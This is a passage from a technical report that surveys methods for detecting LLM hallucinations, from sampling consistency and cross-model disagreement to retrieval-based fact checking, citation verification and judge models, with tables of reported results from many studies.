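Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly repeated errors affect different detectors. They first had a model answer each question at temperature 0. If the answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5 and compared their meanings as semantic entropy does. If all 15 meant the same as the first answer, they called it a "self-consistent error", a strict form of what this report calls a repeated error. Otherwise, they put the error in the varying group. The questions came from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. They removed refusals and used a language model to grade the answers. A manual review disagreed with only 1 of 300 grades.

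For each model, they built one test set in which all the false answers were repeated errors and another in which all were varying errors, with the same number of false answers in each. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model) and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Needs | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
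| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Text | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | Internals | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | Internals | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

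The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. An error enters the repeated group because the model's samples agree, and semantic entropy gives a low score when samples agree. If the detector's own ten samples also agree, the error scores 0 and can at best tie with a true answer. Suppose 80% of true answers also score 0 and the other 20% vary a little. The repeated error ties with the 80%, which counts as half, and scores below the rest, which counts as zero, so the AUROC is 0.40, worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

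The other rows are more informative because those detectors score a single answer without using the samples. They all do worse on repeated errors too, so the difficulty isn't confined to methods that measure agreement. Probes generally score highest on repeated errors, which is some evidence that internals contain information about these errors that the samples don't.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) examined the circularity directly in *The Detectability Gap*. They took three samples per question from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. A diffusion model starts with a masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and PopQA. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three samples contained the correct answer. They called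 the hallucination a "ghost" if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and "flickering" if all three differed. In one ghost, LLaDA answered baseball all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, though he plays football.

The rate of disagreement between samples detected flickering errors with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but ghosts with AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.55. This disagreement score is nearly the same measure as the one used to sort errors into groups (their correlation was between 0.94 and 1.00 in absolute value), so the paper treats the gap as a description of the method and not as independent evidence.

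To reduce the overlap, they kept the groups fixed and changed the score. One new score measured how many words the complete responses shared, and another used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar they were in meaning. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap, originally 0.35 to 0.46, shrank to 0.13 to 0.29 with the shared-word score and 0.08 to 0.26 with the meaning score.

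These corrected scores still come from the same three responses that defined the groups. A stricter test drew 18 samples per question from LLaDA, using nine to assign the group and the other nine to compute the score. The gap in shared words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, where the gap in meaning was 0.02. The test covered only 50 questions per dataset and one model, so the size of the gap remains quite uncertain.

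The corrected scores also show that some ghosts are detectable from text. On PopQA, similarity in meaning separated LLaDA's ghosts from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81. This is probably because the definition of a ghost is loose. One of the three answers can differ, and the surrounding sentences can vary even when the answer doesn't.

### How common repeated errors are

A single AUROC for a sampling check conceals the mix of errors behind it. AUROC is an average over pairs of one false and one true answer, so the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds of error. If $s$ is the share of false answers that are repeated errors,

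$$\text{AUROC} = s\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{varying}}$$

For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were ghosts. The detector scored 0.506 on ghosts and 0.963 on flickering errors. The formula gives 0.609, matching the overall score Darshan and colleagues report. A detector can therefore look mediocre overall even if it works almost perfectly on flickering errors.

Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. When two answers counted as the same only if each implied the other, as in semantic entropy, the range across all models fell from 16–77% to 7–56%.

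The number of samples matters at least as much. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. That answer has a 78% chance of appearing at least twice in three samples, so the error would usually count as a ghost. The chance that it appears in all of 15 samples is about 0.5%, so Tan and colleagues would almost never count it as repeated. The two papers use similar words for different groups of errors, so their figures shouldn't be pooled.

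Temperature also affects which errors repeat across samples. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 94% and 6%. The chance that 15 samples all give the more common answer rises from about 4% to about 40%. Some of the repeated errors found at temperature 0.5 would therefore vary at temperature 1, so a monitor that cannot lower the temperature, as with some recent Claude models, is not at a disadvantage.

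Some of the ghosts may not be confabulations. In one published example, about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that several cathedrals have that name and it could not determine the answer. This reasonable refusal counted as a repeated hallucination because the replies matched and lacked the correct answer. An audit of LLaDA and Dream found that repeated refusals were the main behavior on at most 2.2% of questions. The audit did not cover Llama, which had the highest share of ghosts on PopQA under the stricter matching.

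Training larger models doesn't seem to remove repeated errors. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, varying errors fell sharply as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. This would make sampling checks less accurate as models improve. Suppose a check has an AUROC of 0.45 on repeated errors and 0.90 on varying ones. If a small model makes 100 repeated and 300 varying errors, the overall AUROC is 0.79. If a larger model makes 100 of each, the overall AUROC falls to 0.68, even though the larger model makes half as many errors.

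The cause of repeated errors is still unclear. Popular misconceptions in the training text are an obvious candidate, and Tan and colleagues also suggest biases introduced when developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Darshan and colleagues found that the popularity of a question's subject did not predict which errors on PopQA would be ghosts (AUROC 0.41).

The largest models in this comparison date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones. But there is some evidence that the problem persists in commercial services. Fang and colleagues' test for substituted models succeeds, which shows that a model repeats enough errors to help identify it, but not what share of its errors are repeated.

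### What a second model adds

A monitor can also ask a second model the same question and check whether the two agree. The second model answers the question itself and doesn't judge the first model's answer. Suppose the first model says "baseball" ten times out of ten, while the second says "football" six times and "baseball" four times. The first model's samples all agree with one another, but if each is paired with each of the second model's, 60 of the 100 pairs disagree. That disagreement gives the monitor a reason for suspicion that the first model's samples alone could not.

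Xue and colleagues measured the gain from adding a second model in 20 pairings of five open models. They took a weighted average of the disagreement among the answering model's own responses and the disagreement between the two models' responses, choosing the weight on labeled examples. This average performed close to a neural network trained on both sets of comparisons. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the greatest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Adding a second model helped even when it was weaker than the answering model.

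If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, consulting the second model adds about ten times the computation of the original sampling check. To reduce this, the paper proposes a rule with two thresholds on the first model's disagreement with itself. The monitor passes answers below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and consults the second model only in between. Keeping 95% of the gain still required consulting the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions. Even at 72%, the extra computation in the example with 7 and 70 billion parameters would be about seven times the original check. An operator who accepts 70% of the gain could consult the second model on 40% to 49% of questions.

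A more serious problem than the extra computation is that the rule can miss repeated errors. These produce almost no disagreement among the first model's samples, so they fall below the lower threshold and pass without a second opinion, unless the operator sets that threshold at zero. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that a second opinion is most useful in these low-disagreement cases. In the 5% of answers where the first model's samples disagreed least, wrong answers still had significantly more disagreement between models than correct ones did. The difference faded as the first model's own answers became more varied. This fits the other paper's result that the second model had to be consulted so often, since a gain confined to the middle range would have needed fewer consultations.

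Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. They compared two samples from each of the five models with ten samples from one, so that the total number of samples was the same. Adding the other models improved the average AUROC on every task, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on questions about a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. The gain was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers. Another possible explanation is that the models learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, which the researchers acknowledge would hide errors from this method.

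The study also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. With samples from the answering model alone, the AUROC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude, barely better than guessing. Comparing answers with those of other models raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.58. The two commercial models were well behind the frontier by late 2026, but they are much closer to what people use than the small open models in most of these experiments. The low scores could be explained by a large share of repeated errors or by correct answers that vary on hard questions, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

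Consulting a second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same mistake. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made repeated errors and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them, though it didn't necessarily answer the rest correctly.

In the counts that Darshan and colleagues published for LLaDA and Dream, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 questions. Dream produced the correct answer at least once on 27 of these (10%), repeated a wrong answer of its own on 67 (24%), and gave three different wrong answers on 181 (66%). Dream was rarely correct on these questions, but its answers varied, and that alone would have increased the disagreement between the models. Dream was also correct at least once on 194 of the 219 questions where LLaDA was, so comparing the two models would not have flagged every question.

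Another result from Tan and colleagues is useful to outside monitors, although the paper presents it as part of a method that also uses the answering model's internals. They fed Qwen2.5 7B's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states as it processed them. A monitor that runs the second model on its own machines can do this with text-only access to the answering model.

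| Model whose hidden states the probe reads | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote the answers | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |

A larger outside reader outperformed a probe on the answering model itself. Readers less than half the answering model's size came within about 0.01 of that probe's score. This suggests that much of what a probe detects isn't specific to how the model produced the answer. It may instead reflect how plausible the answer looks or how hard the question is, which any competent reader can represent.

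The table covers one answering model and one set of questions, SciQ. The probes were also trained on labeled errors from SciQ, which favors them, because the answering models' own probes were less accurate on unfamiliar questions. A monitor checking one of the strongest commercial models also has no open model ten times as large to use as a reader. The results for the small readers suggest that monitoring might still work without one, but the experiment would need to be repeated with a much stronger answering model to confirm this.

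### Disturbing the question

All the checks so far keep the question unchanged. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) perturb the question and look at whether the model reacts differently when it is repeating an error than when it knows the answer. They hypothesize that a model learns a real fact from many contexts, so many of its parameters support the answer and small changes to them have little effect, whereas a "stubborn" error comes from memorizing a few noisy examples, so small changes have a large effect. In optimization terms, the fact would sit in a flat minimum and the error in a sharp one.

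1. The model answers a question, for example "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", and a separate program picks out the name.
2. The method computes the gradient for that name, which gives the direction and rate at which changes to the parameters would alter its probability.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and computes the gradient again.
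4. It multiplies the size of the original gradient by a measure of how far the noise changed its direction.

$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\bigr)$$

If the direction barely changes, the cosine is near 1 and the score is near 0, which indicates a fact. Liew and colleagues also measured sharpness directly. On average, it was 2.5 times as great for stubborn errors as for facts, and it had a correlation of 0.855 with their score. They report that the method beats detectors based on entropy and on hidden states. The method requires the model's parameters and hidden states, so customers of a closed service could not use it.

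A customer can reword a question, though. Repeated sampling with the same wording varies only the random choice of tokens, and an error that persists across those samples may disappear when the question is rephrased, as happened with some of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) uses prompts that make the model express doubt or certainty. Asked when the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case about barbed wire was born, a model answered 1839. When it had to begin with "I am not sure but it could be", it answered 1845. The correct year was 1813, and the method flagged the answer. The prompts can also change correct answers. Asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, a model gave the reference answer, Rachel, Nevada, but switched to Las Vegas when it had to express doubt. The method still gave the original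 answer a low suspicion score, so it doesn't treat every change as a sign of error.

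## Experiments that check claims against sources

Retrieval verification checks a model's claims against documents, so it can catch an error that the model repeats every time, which a sampling check can't. When LLaDA answered "baseball" three times for a man who plays football, a single page about him would have exposed the error. The method needs nothing from the model except its text. Its success depends on what people have written down, whether a search finds it, and whether the checker reads it correctly.

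### From a text to a verdict on each claim

Most systems follow the same five steps, and each step can introduce mistakes.

1. **Split the text into claims.** Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict per sentence would be too coarse. But splitting can lose the link between claims. In "she resigned because of the fire", the resignation and the fire may both be real while the "because" is false.
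2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked until the program fills in which film. If it fills in the wrong one, it checks a claim the model never made.
3. **Search for evidence.** A search can miss a page that exists. FActScore looked only at the Wikipedia page of the person described, so it rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's own page confirmed it, but the page of the actor Lanny Flaherty did not.
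4. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a relevant page may contain both years and a checker can easily pick the wrong one.
5. **Return a verdict.** The usual options are supported, contradicted and not enough evidence. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), this scheme comes from FEVER, a benchmark of claims based on Wikipedia sentences. Many later systems merge the last two options into "unsupported", which hides whether a source refutes the claim or no source mentions it.

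### A biography with three false claims

Suppose a model writes a biography of a bridge engineer that contains 20 claims, three of them false. Of the 17 true claims, two concern minor details that nobody has put online. A checker that makes no mistakes of its own would return these verdicts:

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 true claims | Pages that agree | Supported |
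| 2 true claims about minor details | Nothing | No evidence |
| False: she was born in 1931 | A university page that gives 1913 | Contradicted |
| False: she told a colleague over dinner that she disliked the design | Nothing | No evidence |
| False: she won a national medal in 1958 | A local history page that wrongly lists her as the winner | Supported |

A monitor that flags only contradicted claims catches one of the three errors and raises no false alarms. If it also flags claims without evidence, it catches the error about the dinner conversation but wrongly flags two true claims. Either way, it misses the error about the medal, because the search found a page that supported the claim but was wrong.

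Real checkers also misjudge evidence. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Independence between errors is a strong assumption here, because the search may fail on many claims at once when the subject is obscure. For the same average accuracy, clustered errors make both a perfect set of verdicts and a very bad set more likely.

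### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore is the percentage of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. The engineer's biography, with 16 of 20 claims supported, would score 80%. Min and colleagues asked three services for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, human annotators revised it, and a separate group checked the claims against English Wikipedia. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%.

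ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in typical training text. PerplexityAI uses search, and its score still fell by half. This is a problem for a monitor, because it will probably find the fewest pages about obscure people.

Min and colleagues then automated the comparison with Wikipedia, and access to its text made a large difference. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it accepted so many that the estimated score was 82.1%, almost twice the human score of 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate was 47.6%. The best automatic version for each service came within two percentage points of the human score. But these scores are averages, so a checker that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others would still get the score exactly right.

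The label "unsupported" also covered different kinds of cases. In a sample of 30 PerplexityAI claims with that label, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. For another seven, the evidence was that a whole page didn't mention the claim, as with a film role that appeared on neither the actress's page nor the film's. Three were annotators' mistakes, and one was due to contradictory statements within a Wikipedia article.

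SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google Search. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards claims it rates as irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches per claim before giving a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE and FActScore with human judgments on 786 claims from biographies. Three annotators with access to the whole internet judged each claim by majority vote. The table also includes BAFE, the paper's own system, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim.

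| System | Agreement with humans | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE did worse than BAFE despite its extra searches because search snippets lack context and repeated searches return duplicates and noise. If errors were independent, SAFE's rate of agreement would give it about a 3% chance of 20 correct verdicts in a row. BAFE, however, never rechecks a claim that its Wikipedia page supports, so it would accept the mistake about the medal if Wikipedia contained it.

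The same study found that longer texts need more checking, out of proportion to their length. In GPT-4o's biographies, the supported share of claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it can reliably produce.

### How many false claims get through

Agreement with humans counts verdicts of supported and unsupported together, so a system can score well on mostly true text while missing many of the errors. Zheng and colleagues separately measured the share of unsupported claims that each system accepted. The table gives their results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labeled claims. The number of searches is an average over this set and a second one. VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could settle, FIRE searches until it is confident of a verdict, and VeriFastScore uses a model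 trained to extract and check claims together.

| System | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 61% | 0 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FIRE | 48% | 38 |
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Search helped GPT-4.1 in some pipelines but not in SAFE, and Claude Opus 4.8 without search did better than several older pipelines with it. The figures also leave out claims that a system never extracted or worded too differently from the reference list to match, and a monitor would miss errors in those claims too.

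Zheng and colleagues' system, EAVer, reduces the number of searches by grouping related claims and reusing evidence. It also skips the search when it is confident about every claim in a group. This is efficient, but if the checker has learned the same misconception as the model that wrote the text, it may accept an error that a search could have caught.

Long research reports produce the opposite kind of mistake. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from 15 reports that AI agents had written after searching the literature. Evidence for such a sentence is often spread across a whole paper, so the paper's system, DeepFact-Eval, summarizes full documents and asks follow-up questions about the details, whereas SAFE relies on search snippets. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1, except in the last row.

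| System | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not given |

SAFE rejected most of the supported claims because it found no snippet that confirmed them. About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. GPT-Researcher came close to accepting every claim and, judging by its figures, accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones.

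Specialists working alone were right on only 60.8% of claims with known answers, so Huang and colleagues let automatic checkers challenge the test's labels and had the specialists settle each dispute. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. But DeepFact-Eval was one of the challengers, so the final labels may favor it. The researchers acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a benchmark in this way.

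They also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing benchmarks and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the human label. After this review, its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. The reviewers attributed more than 60% of the disagreements to faulty or ambiguous labels rather than errors by the checker. They reviewed only the disagreements, so the review could not have lowered the score.

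At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that checking an ordinary article costs over 20 cents, while the least expensive models generate one for about 0.1 cents. Web searches make up about two-thirds of that checking cost. Limited budgets, the basis of a theorem by Mason and Anand, are therefore a practical concern even when the evidence is public.

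### References to sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because a real source doesn't say what the text attributes to it. Existence should be easier to check, since public databases list most academic papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this in *HALLMARK* with real references to machine-learning papers and false ones, most of which they made by altering real entries or having a model invent new ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it, assuming that 2% of references are false, the rate the researchers consider realistic.

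| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82% | 5% | 25% |
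| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 if undecided | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database searches raised GPT-5.1's detection rate but also its false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, although each database covers only part of the literature. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or its details conflict with a record. The two rows with bibtex-updater probably overstate performance, because the researchers developed that program alongside the benchmark.

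The models working from memory had the most trouble with small changes, such as an author list taken from another paper or a title that differed by a word or two. Most of them also flagged many genuine papers that appeared after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025.

At least one commercial tool catches false references in real papers at about the same rate as artificial ones. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, report that GPTZero caught 1,809 of 2,500 generated fakes and 338 of 467 false references found in real papers, or 72% of each. Some fakes can be detected without a database. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a classifier on features of the reference text alone, and it had an AUROC of 0.83 on references from models not represented in its training data. Such a classifier could help a monitor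 decide which references to look up first.

Fabricated references may be much rarer than 2% in practice. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers with about 97 million references, or 39 per paper. One paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. If each affected paper in early 2026 had one fake, about one reference in 11,000 would be fabricated. A checker that wrongly flags 4% of real references would then raise more than 400 false alarms for every fake.

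A missing record is also weak evidence that a model invented the source, because people made mistakes in references before language models existed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore uses the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and attributes only the excess to models. Some confirmed fabrications are only partly invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 100 cases from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, that classified 66 as complete fabrications and 27 as references with some corrupted details.

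### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that a claim is true. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports and found that more than 94% of links worked for 12 of them. Yet the share of cited claims that passed a fact-check ranged from 24% to 77%. Min and colleagues had earlier found that citations in PerplexityAI's biographies were about as common on unsupported sentences (37.6%) as on supported ones (36.0%).

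To catch these errors, a monitor has to open the source and check whether it supports the claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five automatic checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Checker | Unsupported citations caught | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
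| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The checkers differ mostly in strictness. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI ranked claim-source pairs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but had different thresholds for counting a claim as supported. As a result, the measured share of unsupported citations in the same AI agents' reports ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag, so a low overall rate from one of them doesn't identify the bad citations.

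Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold with human-labelled examples. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, for instance, an operator finds the score below which about 90% of the labelled unsupported examples fall, then flags every citation at or below that score. The catch rate is guaranteed only if new errors resemble the labelled ones, and a strict target can mean rejecting many good citations.

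### Combining lookup with signals from the model

Su and colleagues built a common test to compare 13 methods based on signals from the model with four lookup methods, which had to find their own evidence in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered 500 questions from each of six sets, and a larger model graded the answers using the reference answer and evidence. Human reviewers agreed with 97% to 99% of the grades in a sample.

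Neither approach won consistently. The best model-based method beat the best lookup method on four of the six question sets for Llama and on three for Qwen. This comparison slightly favors the model-based methods, because their best score came from 13 candidates and lookup's came from four.

Lookup failed mainly when the search found nothing useful. Without a relevant page, the checker rejected the correct answer that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film. It also accepted a false answer about who wrote the theme from the TV series *S.W.A.T.* With the right page, it judged both correctly. Model-based methods failed on answers that could be phrased in many ways. They flagged a correct statement that John Ford directed *Stagecoach*, apparently because of the model's uncertainty about the wording. When a method of one type was wrong, a method of the other type was right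 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type.

Su and colleagues tried two simple ways to combine them. One averages the two suspicion scores. The other uses the lookup verdict if the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and the model's uncertainty only if the search finds no evidence. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six question sets.

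| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Lookup with a language model as checker | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Lookup first, uncertainty if no evidence | 0.79 | 0.73 |

For Llama, the fallback rule did much better than either method alone, but plain averaging didn't help. A combination had the best score in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, so Su and colleagues' claim that combinations "consistently" beat single methods is slightly too strong. For Qwen, the fallback rule did no better than guessing on one set of multi-step questions.

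All the combinations they tested used token probabilities or the model's internals, so it is uncertain how much a monitor that sees only text would gain. Such a monitor could use disagreement between samples as its fallback signal. In the engineer's biography, this might flag the dinner conversation if the model described it differently each time, but it wouldn't flag the medal, because the search would return "supported" and the fallback would never run.

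### Errors that lookup cannot reach

Even good search software can't find evidence about private or unrecorded facts, so claims about them remain labeled "no evidence." A system that reports every unconfirmed claim as false will mislabel many true details of ordinary people's lives.

Errors in the sources are harder to notice because the checker still gives a confident verdict. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article in which one passage credited a producer with several awards for a film, while a table listed only one. A checker that retrieves only the passage will accept the wrong number. Comparing independent sources helps, but several websites may have copied the same mistake. Fabricated references in published papers could add to the problem, since a search for the fabricated title may find the paper that cites it.

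Checking the claims in a text also doesn't detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she was restored to it and became queen. Every claim in such a biography may be true and the account still misleading. FActScore doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. To catch them, a monitor would need a separate list of what the text should contain.

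Lucky guesses also pass a check against sources, such as a birth year that the model picked at random and got right. Asking the model again might reveal the guess, because the year would probably change, but a monitor that then flagged the original answer would be flagging a true statement.

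## Experiments that use another model as judge

Most lookup systems end with a language model that processes the evidence and outputs a verdict. A monitor can also skip the search and have a model judge whether the answer is right, which takes a second or two and requires only text. Unlike the second model in a sampling check, a judge is given the answer, and its verdict depends on its knowledge and reading comprehension.

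### Truth and support

A judge model can be asked whether a statement is true or whether a given document supports it. It answers the first question from what it learned in training and the second by reading the document. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination-detection benchmarks, separates the two because a document can support a false statement or fail to support a true one.

In the bridge engineer example, a support judge given the local history page that wrongly lists her as a medal winner should pass the claim about the medal. That verdict is correct even though the claim is false, because the judge is only checking whether the page supports it. If the page doesn't give her birth year, the same judge should reject "She was born in 1913", which is true. A truth judge could in principle get both right, but it has probably learned little about a minor engineer and may guess. It answers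 from memory, so it has the same weakness as the model it checks, as when ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies without access to Wikipedia.

### Scoring support one sentence at a time

To judge whether a source supports a claim, experiments often use an entailment classifier, a small model that takes two texts and assigns one of three labels. The label is *entailment* if anyone who accepts the first text must accept the second, *contradiction* if the two can't both be true, and *neutral* otherwise. To check a whole summary, a common procedure is to compare each summary sentence with every passage of the source and keep that sentence's highest entailment score.

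The table applies this to a summary of a short contract, with invented scores. The contract's three clauses are the column headings.

| Summary sentence | "Invoices are payable within 30 days" | "Late payments bear 4% interest" | "Either party may leave with 90 days' notice" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is due in 30 days | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Late payers owe 4% interest | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
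| Either party can leave with 60 days' notice | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Keeping the highest score makes sense because one supporting passage is enough. The monitor then has to combine the three numbers on the right. Their average is 0.66, so a monitor that flags summaries below 0.5 would pass this one even though it gives a false notice period. Using the lowest score, 0.08, would catch the error.

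Using the lowest score, however, makes false alarms likely in long texts. If the classifier gives a low score to 3% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a correct summary of 30 sentences has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Averaging can miss real errors, since one false sentence among 30 barely changes the average. A monitor that reports a verdict for each sentence avoids having to choose between the two methods, provided someone has time to read the verdicts.

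Comparing a claim with one passage at a time also fails when its support is spread across several passages. If one passage says the engineer joined a firm in 1950 and another says she left eight years later, neither alone entails "She left in 1958". A general language model can read the whole document at once, which should help, though it requires more computation.

### What judges catch

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Sol with five "decision models", which choose among preset verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed. Guessing scores 50%. The first two columns show how well the models judged whether answers were true. The third shows their results on RAGTruth,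 a 2024 benchmark in which people marked unsupported statements in answers based on supplied documents. The prices are calculated from the study's total costs.

| Judge | Contradicts known facts | Fabricated facts | Unsupported by the document | Price of 1,000 support checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.6% | 82.0% | 82.7% | $4.10 |
| Perplexity Decider | 78.9% | 79.9% | 82.7% | $0.03 |
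| jev | 75.0% | 80.7% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8% | 82.7% | 64.0% | $0.16 |
| d1 | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.8% | $0.07 |
| clef | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% | $0.41 |

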